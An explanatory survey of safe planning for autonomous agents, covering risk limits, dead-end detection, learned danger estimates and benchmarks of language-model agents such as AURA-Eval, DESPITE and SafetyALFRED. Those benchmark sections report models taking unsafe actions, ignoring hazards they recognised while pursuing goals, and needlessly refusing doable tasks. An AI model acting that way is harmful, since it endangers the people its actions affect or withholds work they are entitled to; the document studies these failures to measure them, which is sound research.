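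The probabilities in CIRCA depend on how long the system has been in a state. After a collision alarm, for example, the chance of a collision is highest immediately and then falls, because the other aircraft either hits or passes. An action counts as preventing a failure if it takes effect before the cumulative chance of that failure reaches a small value ε. Atkins and colleagues compared plans with and without the probabilities in flight simulations and concluded only that the probabilities may improve CIRCA's performance. They kept the models simple because, they say, the data for more complex ones would probably have taken too long to enter.

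### Seeking reward within a limit

Maeda and colleagues separate the two aims more completely. In the first stage, the planner ignores rewards and looks for the least threatening policy. It then allows an action in a state only if the chance of an accident is at most x when the agent takes that action and follows the least threatening policy afterwards. If no action meets this limit, the agent must take the least threatening one. In the second stage, the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can with the allowed actions.

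If the limit for a mission of T turns is c, the limit for a single action is

x = c / T

With a mission limit of 0.05 and 100 turns, each action may carry a risk of at most 0.0005. This allows for the worst case, in which the agent departs from the safest policy at every turn. A longer mission lowers the limit for each action, which gives the agent less freedom. Maeda and colleagues prove that the whole mission stays within its limit if every action does and the least threatening policy has a threat of at most x at the start.

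The method was tested on simulated tasks. In one, the agent had to leave a room without touching randomly moving obstacles. The method was compared with a program that searched three steps ahead before every move, and with learning agents that lost reward for each collision. All the learning agents trained with eight obstacles. The table gives the average reward and the share of runs with a crash.

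| Obstacles | Two-stage method | Three-step search | Small collision penalty | Large collision penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.2, 0% | 77.5, 5% | 77.2, 4% | 4.4, 17% |
| 8 | 69.1, 0% | 65.3, 20% | 47.1, 38% | −1.0, 24% |
| 15 | 33.0, 2% | 36.6, 45% | 16.5, 66% | −16.8, 51% |

The two-stage agent was by far the safest and usually earned the most. It took 1.2 seconds per run, compared with 285 seconds for the three-step search. The agent with the large penalty collected almost no reward and still crashed often. Its poor results came more from the training than from penalties in general, because an exact planner with a large enough penalty would have found the safest policy.

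On the racetrack used for training, the two-stage agent earned 1,439 points without crashing, while a four-step search earned 1,055 and crashed in 35 per cent of runs. On a new circular track, neither crashed, but the two-stage agent earned only 130 points because of its caution, while the search earned 351.

In the racetrack and obstacle tests, Maeda and colleagues measured threat as if the agent would afterwards steer and change speed at random, because the least threatening policy was too hard to compute. They also estimated threat from simulated paths only five steps long and added up the threats from separate obstacles. The low crash rates are therefore an experimental result and don't follow from the proof. Assuming random driving is pessimistic, which may explain both the safety and the lost points.

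### Recklessness and needless refusal in language-model agents

Agents controlled by large language models also have to weigh a task against its dangers, though they usually do so without an explicit formula. A test that counts only unsafe actions would give a perfect score to an agent that refused every request. To detect both unsafe actions and needless refusals, *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of scenarios that differ in whether the agent can carry out the request safely.

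Suppose a user asks a smart-home agent to save power by turning off appliances. If the user leaves the choice of appliances open, the agent can avoid the danger by leaving the refrigerator and the security camera on. If the user asks it to turn off everything, it can't fulfil the request without causing harm. When no action both fulfils the request and avoids the danger, the agent should warn the user, ask for confirmation, suggest something else or refuse.

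Shang and colleagues built 1,249 test items from 157 records of agents using software tools. They cut off each record at a critical moment and asked 20 models to write the next thought and action. A panel of three language models, all from the 20 tested, judged each result by majority vote. Replacing any judge from the same company as the tested model changed the share of actions judged safe by at most 2 percentage points.

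| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe way existed | Unsafe actions when none existed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading general models | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| Other general models with open weights | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

Every model acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way to complete the task. The leading models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rarely refused a task they could do safely. When they couldn't do it safely, they most often suggested an alternative, but they still acted unsafely in at least a quarter of cases. The other general models more often carried out the request. They behaved as if they followed a rule that puts the goal first, although the test doesn't show how any model weighs its options.

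Models with special safety training refused more often than other open-weight models when there was a safe way to do the task, yet they still acted unsafely in 24.5 to 47.5 per cent of all cases. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3 32B hardly ever refused, and they often carried out requests that they could not fulfil safely. Recognising the danger helped, but even when Llama-3.1-8B described the likely harm in its reasoning, about half of its actions were unsafe.

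The exact percentages are uncertain because, in a check of 84 actions, the safety verdicts of a panel of five judging models matched the human verdicts 78.6 per cent of the time. However, the difference between the two kinds of scenario appeared in all 20 models and in the 408 closely matched pairs, so random errors by the judges are unlikely to explain it. Each item also tests only one decision, whereas an agent in use might correct a mistake on its next step or make it worse.

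Shang and colleagues also changed one source of risk at a time. When they removed the chance for anyone to review an action before it took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe. Increasing the number of people or things affected did this in 14 of 78 cases. In one scenario, models asked for confirmation before sending customers' personal data outside the company. When the user had instead approved the sharing in advance and was unavailable, the models sent the data. This example is less clear-cut because the change removed a safeguard but also gave the models permission.

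## Where danger labels come from and how they fail

The language models in AURA-Eval had to work out for themselves what could go wrong, whereas a planner with a danger measure starts from an explicit model that lists events, failure states and perhaps probabilities. Its danger scores are wrong wherever that model is wrong. The danger labels may come from an expert, a computation, recorded experience or a language model, and each source tends to produce its own kind of error.

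### The event nobody wrote down

The crossing has one event in which an empty small platform vanishes and another in which the platform vanishes under the agent. Chrpa, Rytíř and Horčík describe the ship problems the same way in *Acting in Dynamic Environments*, with one event that moves a ship to a free cell and another that moves it onto the underwater vehicle and destroys the vehicle. An expert listing such events could include the harmless one and forget the fatal one.

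Suppose the expert's model omits the event of a small platform vanishing with the agent on it. None of the remaining events can hurt the agent, so the model has no dead ends and every state in it counts as safe.

| Danger of a small platform | Correct model | Fatal event missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count while standing on it | 1 | ∞ |
| dang of stepping onto it | 0 | ∞ |
| Failure probability of waiting there for three turns | 0.66 | 0 |

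With the correct model, the safe-state agent waited on the left bank when platform 1 was medium and platform 2 was small. With the faulty model, it sets off in the same situation, because every place on the route now counts as a safe place to stop. If platform 2 is still there a turn later, the agent steps onto it and has a 30 per cent chance of dying. In the faulty model only empty platforms vanish, so standing on a platform appears to preserve it.

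Leaving out a helpful event has the opposite effect and makes safe states look dangerous. If the expert forgets that platforms reappear, a vanished platform closes the crossing forever in the model. An agent on the left bank with two large platforms ahead then has a danger count of 3, although nothing threatens it. The team will probably notice this mistake because the agent behaves strangely, whereas a missing fatal event may stay hidden until an agent dies.

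An expert also has to decide which events can happen in the same turn. Chrpa and colleagues describe a model in which the expert makes this choice for pairs of events that are not independent, such as one vessel leaving a cell while another enters it. Suppose two ships are in line, with the vehicle's cell just beyond the front ship, and only the rear ship can enter that cell. If the ships can move in the same turn, the rear ship needs two turns to hit the vehicle. If the expert allows only independent events to coincide, the rear ship has to wait for the front one to leave and needs three turns. The event list is complete in both cases, but the second rule may overestimate the vehicle's remaining time by one turn.

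Some experts label states directly, for example by writing the formula that identifies safe states. In the platform example, the correct formula covers states where the agent is alive and on solid ground. If an expert also counts agents on large platforms as safe, a program can find the error by searching for a sequence of events that leads from a supposedly safe state to a dead end. This works because the model still includes the fatal event, and the search can't find events that the model leaves out.

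### General rules about hazards

A household robot will encounter objects and rooms that no expert has listed. In *Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects*, Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues therefore propose that experts write general rules, called safety principles. The robot applies these rules to a model of the world that it can learn and revise. One rule is that plastic close to intense heat is dangerous, because it may burn or give off toxic vapours. If the robot's knowledge base describes a bowl as plastic and a stove as hot, the robot can use the rule to recognise that putting the bowl on the stove is dangerous. Without the rule, a robot told to put the bowl beside the sink might choose the stove because it has a suitable flat surface.

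The robot generates the situations its actions could lead to, then checks each one against the rules. If a rule applies, the robot calculates the risk, which is the expected harm as a percentage of the harm in the worst possible accident. The planner searches for the path with the lowest total score, where each step adds 1 plus the risk percentage of the next situation.

Ertle and colleagues also want the robot to keep some distance from danger in case it makes a bad decision. They calculate the risk it would face if it chose its next n actions at random:

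RPₙ = Mⁿ × Rᵀ

M contains the probabilities of moving between situations by random choice, and R contains the risk values. If one of three actions is fatal, the risk for n = 1 is 33 per cent. If the robot is one step further back, where one of three actions leads to that situation and the others are harmless, the risk is 0 for n = 1 and 11 per cent for n = 2. This measure gives a warning at the edge of the cliff, where the danger count gives none, because it includes the robot's own mistakes. However, it depends on how many harmless actions the modeller lists. With nine harmless actions instead of two, the risk from the same fatal action falls to 10 per cent.

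The approach worked in a small arcade game with acid pools and a monster. In a version without the monster, the planner chose a nine-step detour instead of a shorter path beside the acid. With the monster present and an emerald to collect, the planner found a 30-step plan that had no risk for n = 1. For n = 2, the plan took 42 steps and still had a risk of 37.5 per cent at one point. Ertle and colleagues used only one level and one safety principle, so the example demonstrates the calculation more than it tests the rules.

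The rules are deliberately too broad. For example, the plastic rule also covers heat-resistant plastic until somebody adds an exception. Missing rules are a more serious problem. Ertle and colleagues accept that if complete hazard knowledge is impossible, only experience can provide evidence of safety. They also assume that the robot recognises every relevant object, which they admit is not trivial. The robot can correct its model when a prediction fails, but if it learns about a fire hazard from a fire, the fire has already done damage.

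### Proving that a state is a dead end

Once a model exists, a program can derive some labels without an expert. A *dead-end detector* is a quick test that marks a state only when no plan can lead from it to the goal, though it may miss some dead ends.

In 2016, Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner proposed looking for *traps*. A trap is a set of states that contains no goal state and that no action leads out of, so every state in it is a dead end. For example, two rooms with no exit form a trap if the robot's goal is outside them. A program can describe this trap with two partial states, "robot in room A" and "robot in room B", and ignore everything else, such as the battery level or furniture positions.

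The program can find traps before it starts to plan:

1. It lists all partial states up to a chosen size, for example every combination of two facts.
2. It removes every partial state that does not contradict the goal.
3. It removes every partial state from which an action may lead outside the list.
4. It repeats the third step until the list stops changing. The remaining partial states describe a trap.

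Long lists make this slow, and short partial states may miss the facts that matter. A year later, Steinmetz and Hoffmann's *Search and Learn* changed the method in two ways. One change allows a trap to have exits if a detector already recognises the states they lead to as dead ends. For example, the two rooms can still form a trap if room B has a door that leads only into a pit.

They also had the program learn traps while it searches for a plan. When the search has exhausted a group of connected states and every exit leads to a known dead end, the group is a trap. The program then tries to extend the trap to states it has not visited. For each state in the group, it keeps one fact that contradicts the goal and adds other facts only as needed to keep the trap closed. If the search visited room A with a full battery and room B with a half-full one, the program leaves out the battery level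 because it made no difference, so the learned trap covers both rooms at every battery level.

Steinmetz and Hoffmann tested the method on 691 impossible planning tasks. The program had 30 minutes to prove that each one had no solution.

| Tasks | Total | Search alone | Traps found beforehand | Traps learned during search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited resources, such as fuel | 325 | 34 | 37 | 304 |
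| All others | 366 | 148 | 162 | 141 |

Almost all of the benefit came from tasks with limited resources. In the peg solitaire puzzles, the program learned nothing that applied to new states, so the learning only used up time. Learned traps also helped when the program already had strong detectors. Adding them to a modified version of Aidos, the winner of the 2016 competition for proving tasks unsolvable, raised its total from 544 to 586 tasks.

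These planners assume that only the agent acts. To use traps in a world with events, a program can treat the events as extra actions. A trap is then a situation that neither the agent's actions nor the events can lead out of. The dead agent on the platforms is in such a trap, because no move or event gives it a location again.

A detector that overlooks dead ends can make the danger count too high, just as an incomplete list of dead-end events can. The tests don't show how often this would happen to an acting agent, because Steinmetz and Hoffmann measured whether the program could prove whole tasks impossible.

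### Deciding whether failure is avoidable

A different computation determines whether any policy is certain to avoid failure from a given state. It helps in testing a neural network that controls an agent. If a test run ends in a crash, the tester has to label the states along the way as safe or unsafe to find the decision that made the crash unavoidable. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* compares several programs that do this labeling.

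One program, Prop-U, works backwards from the failure states and marks a state as unsafe once every action in it may lead to an unsafe state. Its running time grows linearly with the number of transitions in the model. But the test problems had so many failure states that Prop-U ran out of memory while listing them.

TarjanSafe, an older program, works forwards from the state in question. It picks an action, examines every state the action may lead to, picks an action in each of those, and so on. Returning to a state on the current path is harmless, because an agent that goes round a loop without failing can do so forever. However, TarjanSafe labels a loop as safe only after examining the whole loop, and until then it may examine the same states again on every route that leads to them. One family of problems with d layers has 2d + 2 states but 2ᵈ routes, so with 30 layers TarjanSafe would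 follow more than a billion routes through 62 states.

The new program, iPI, avoids this repetition:

1. It starts at the state in question and tries the actions in a fixed order, looking for one that leads to no state already marked unsafe.
2. It treats each state it has visited as possibly safe and does not examine it again in the same pass.
3. If every action in a state may lead to an unsafe state, it marks that state as unsafe permanently.
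4. It starts a new pass if it met any unsafe state, and stops when a pass meets none or when the initial state is unsafe.

iPI needs repeated passes because a state that looked possibly safe early on may depend on one that iPI later marks as unsafe. Each inconclusive pass marks at least one more state as unsafe, so there can't be more passes than states.

On the existing test problems, which included stacking blocks, delivering packages and following a car, iPI and TarjanSafe were about equally fast. The iPI variants solved almost all of these problems within a second. In a version of the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird has to fly past obstacles forever, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially compared with iPI's when a safe policy existed. When none existed, both programs usually detected this early.

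Both programs are fast because safe policies in these problems often visit few states, which isn't true of the platforms. On the five-by-five grid, staying on solid ground is a safe policy, but to verify it a program has to visit all 16,777,216 arrangements of the other 12 platforms. The expert's formula needs only the agent's position. Computation is more useful where nobody knows a formula, although it proves safety only in the model, not in the world.

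### Learning dead ends from experience

When nobody can write a good model, an agent may learn which actions are dangerous from records of past results. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues use the term *exploration risk* for undesirable results that the agent cannot predict because it has not tried the actions often enough. More experience can remove this risk, but someone outside the agent still has to define which results are undesirable.

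*Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that learn by trial and error. It defines a dead end as a state from which every way of acting eventually ends in failure, so the unharmed robot in the closed rooms is not in one. The agent learns a separate value Q(s, a) from a reward of −1 when it fails and 0 otherwise, with no discount for later failures. The correct value is therefore minus the lowest probability of failure that the agent can still achieve after taking action a in state s. The agent estimates this probability from experience, whereas a shield looks it up in a model.

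The value limits how often the agent may choose each action:

π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The agent may never take an action that is certain to end in failure, and it may take one with a 30 per cent chance of failure at most 70 per cent of the time. The rule satisfies a condition that Fatemi and colleagues call security. Under this condition, if an action leads to a dead end with a probability of at least 1 − λ, the agent chooses it with a probability of at most λ. The rule meets the condition because failure is certain after a dead end, so an action's probability of failure is at least as high as its probability of leading to a dead end.

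The cap still allows a lot of danger. An agent that takes a 30 per cent risk 70 per cent of the time has a 21 per cent chance of ruin from a single decision. The cap may be acceptable in a video game, where the agent can start again and would otherwise spend much of its training time in hopeless situations, but it is far too lenient for an underwater vehicle.

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-Risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues applied the idea to records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. They trained one network to estimate the risk of death and another to estimate the chance of recovery, and used the second to confirm the first's warnings. They concluded that medical dead ends occur in these records and that some treatments increased the risk of reaching one. Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi later extended the method to learn the spread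 of possible outcomes, not just the average, so that a small chance of a very bad outcome could trigger a warning.

Records include only the actions people tried. If every patient in a certain condition received the same treatment and died, the condition looks like a dead end even if another treatment would have saved them. Researchers can't go back and give those patients the other treatment, and trying it on new patients may be unethical.

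Rare disasters also leave few examples to learn from. If an action is fatal once in 1,000 attempts, the agent needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one death. If it estimates danger as the share of failures so far, the estimate stays at 0 until the first death, and the cap stays at 1, which is no restriction. Careful operators avoid the action, so the records contain even fewer attempts. The team could generate accidents in a simulator, but whoever programs them may forget the same event that a modeller would.

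### Danger points and language models

A language model's training text describes many more accidents than a robot will ever experience, so the model might supply the missing labels. It might also plan safely without explicit labels. As a planner, it can fail by producing a plan that doesn't work, by overlooking the danger, or by identifying the danger and proceeding anyway. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) separates the first failure from the other two.

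Their benchmark, DESPITE, attaches danger to actions. Each dangerous action a has a condition cₐ and a number of points δₐ. If the agent takes the action in a state where the condition is true, the points are added to a running total d:

dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + δₐ if cₐ is true in the state before the action, and dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ otherwise

A plan is safe if it reaches the goal and its final danger total is at most d_max. Putting a knife on a table adds points to the total if a child is near the table, while putting it in a drawer adds none.

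Zhang and colleagues set both the starting total and the limit to 0, so a single dangerous action makes the plan unsafe. The formula also allows a higher limit and negative points for actions such as cleaning up a spill. A plan could then do harm and cancel the points later, because only the final total counts. Cancelling the points may be reasonable for a wet floor that is dried before anyone crosses it, but not for an injury.

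DeepSeek-V3.1, a language model, drafted the tasks and their danger conditions from collections of household tasks, a database of social norms and hospital records of injuries. Of 33,728 drafts, 15,509 failed automatic checks. Human reviewers then rejected almost a third of the rest, including more than half of those based on social norms, which left 12,279 tasks in the final benchmark. Generating the labels cost about one cent per accepted task, but they needed a lot of checking.

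The 23 tested models received the initial state, the goal and the available actions, but not the danger conditions. The input could state that a child was near the table, but the models had to infer what would be dangerous. The main results come from 1,044 tasks that Zhang and colleagues selected because they had proved difficult for seven models.

| Model | Plan works | Plan works and is safe | Plan avoids danger, whether or not it works |
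|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 99.5% | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 44.8% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52.5% | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without reasoning | 51.4% | 19.0% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5% | 0.0% | 41.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the model that planned best, failed to find a working plan for only 0.4 per cent of the tasks but produced a dangerous plan for about 28 per cent. Every task had a safe solution, because Zhang and colleagues kept only those for which ordinary planning software, given the danger conditions, could find a safe plan. The language models were not given the danger labels, and most were poor at inferring them.

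Larger models planned much better but avoided danger only slightly more often. Among the 18 open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a 27-point increase in the percentage of plans that worked and a 4.5-point increase in the percentage that avoided danger. The percentage of plans that did both was close to the product of these two percentages, so a larger model can appear safer simply because more of its plans work.

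The last column of the table needs to be read with some caution, because the checking program also scores plans that can't be carried out. For these, it makes each action's preconditions true, applies the action's effects and skips any action that doesn't exist, so a plan made up entirely of invented actions would count as avoiding danger. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 plans by hand and agreed with the program's result every time. But for a model like Llama 3.2 3B, whose plans almost never work, the 41.4 per cent is still weak evidence that it recognises danger.

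The models performed worse on some hazards than others. GPT-5 produced safe working plans for 86.9 per cent of tasks with physical dangers but only 63.5 per cent of those involving privacy or social norms. Safety also fell when Zhang and colleagues added up to 64 useless actions to a task. GPT-5 mini still produced working plans almost every time, but its share of safe plans dropped by 22.9 percentage points. This is worrying because a robot in a real kitchen has many irrelevant options. The tests date from November 2025, and newer models may do better.

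### Recognising a hazard and removing it

Noticing a hazard is useful only if the agent acts on it. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could notice hazards and whether they could remove them, using the same hazards for both tests in 30 simulated kitchens. The six kinds of hazard included a lit stove, metal in a microwave, a phone in a sink and an open refrigerator. The agent had to remove a hazard before taking another step towards its goal.

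Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tested 11 models that can process images. In one test, each model had to detect and identify any hazard in a scene. In the other, it had to choose the next action in a household task. The table shows average results when the models also received a written description of the objects in the scene. In the fourth column, one copy of the model first looked for hazards and passed its answer to another copy, which chose the action. False alarms are reports of a hazard where the researchers had placed none.

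| Model | Recognised the hazard | Took the right action against it | Took the right action with a second copy's help | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% | 60.1% | not tested | 87.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 60.8% | 12.3% | 28.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 57.2% | 19.7% | 32.5% | 57.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.0% | 7.0% | 25.1% | 78.1% |

Poor planning alone cannot explain why Qwen 3 VL 32B recognised far more hazards than it removed. In scenes without a hazard, the model chose the expected action in 80.7 per cent of object-handling steps. In scenes with a hazard, most of its wrong actions were steps towards the goal. It recognised 75.7 per cent of the dangerous objects in microwaves but took the right action against only 0.7 per cent of them. With help from a second copy of the model, it took the right action against 71.1 per cent. The model could therefore remove the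 object but rarely did so while working on a task.

The second copy only partly solved the problem. For Qwen 3 VL 32B, it reduced the share of correct actions against lit stoves from 71.2 to 43.7 per cent. Even with the second copy, the model acted correctly on far fewer hazards than it could recognise.

Some of the failures may be due to strict scoring. A model had to choose exactly the expected action and state that its aim was to remove a hazard, so a model that switched off the stove but gave another reason would have failed. On the other hand, Torres-Fonseca and colleagues gave the models the correct history of actions at every step, so earlier mistakes could not accumulate as they would in a real kitchen. The result for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from only 100 examples because of the cost.

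The false alarms make it difficult to use these models as a source of labels. If a robot had to deal with every hazard Gemini 2.5 Pro reported before continuing its task, it would stop in most harmless scenes. Some reports may describe real dangers that happened to be in the kitchen, but others made no sense, such as a warning that a kettle might fall on a stove that was switched off and far away. Checking the labels before a planner uses them, as in DESPITE, would remove many such errors, but people would have to know in advance which objects and actions the robot will encounter.

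### Keeping several models

An agent that doubts its model can keep several and score each action under all of them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for an upper bound on the probability of harm when nobody knows which model is true. A simplified version of such a test works as follows:

1. Give each model a starting probability.
2. After each observation, update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of models that predicted the observation well.
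3. Drop a model once its probability falls below δ times its starting value, where δ is a small number such as 0.01.
4. Calculate the probability of harm from the intended action under each remaining model, and reject the action if the highest result exceeds a limit.

If the true model is on the list, the chance that it is ever dropped is at most δ. When the true model generates the observations, the reciprocal of its probability does not rise on average from one observation to the next. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate of harm is never below the true value, however long the agent acts.

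For example, suppose an agent has two models of a small platform. In model A, the platform never vanishes while something is standing on it. In model B, it vanishes with a probability of 0.3 per turn while something is standing on it. The agent starts with a probability of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. It then watches a dummy stand on one for 10 turns without the platform vanishing, which reduces the probability of B to about 0.003.

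An agent that averaged the two models would now put the risk of stepping onto the platform at about 0.001, so with a limit of 0.05 it would take the step. An agent using the cautious test with δ = 0.01 keeps model B until that model's probability falls below 0.001, so it puts the risk at 0.3 and rejects the step. After 14 turns without an accident, it drops B and allows the step. If B were true, the dummy would survive that long only 0.7 per cent of the time, which is within the permitted 1 per cent.

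This caution delays the agent longest when the disaster is rare and the limit is strict. If the platform vanishes with a probability of 0.001 per turn in model B, the agent has to watch about 4,700 turns without an accident before it can drop B. With a limit of 0.0005 per action, as in the example of a 100-turn mission with a total limit of 0.05, the agent could not step onto the platform until it had dropped B.

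One remaining model is also enough to rule out an action, even if every other model predicts no harm. With enough different models, the test may reject every action, including doing nothing. The agent then needs a fallback that someone else has judged safe. Finding the most pessimistic plausible model is also a hard computing problem, and Bengio and colleagues leave open several steps towards a practical version.

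The guarantee depends most on the true model being on the list. Adding models helps only if they differ in relevant ways. For example, if none of them includes a platform vanishing under the agent, the estimated harm is zero under every model, and so is the bound.
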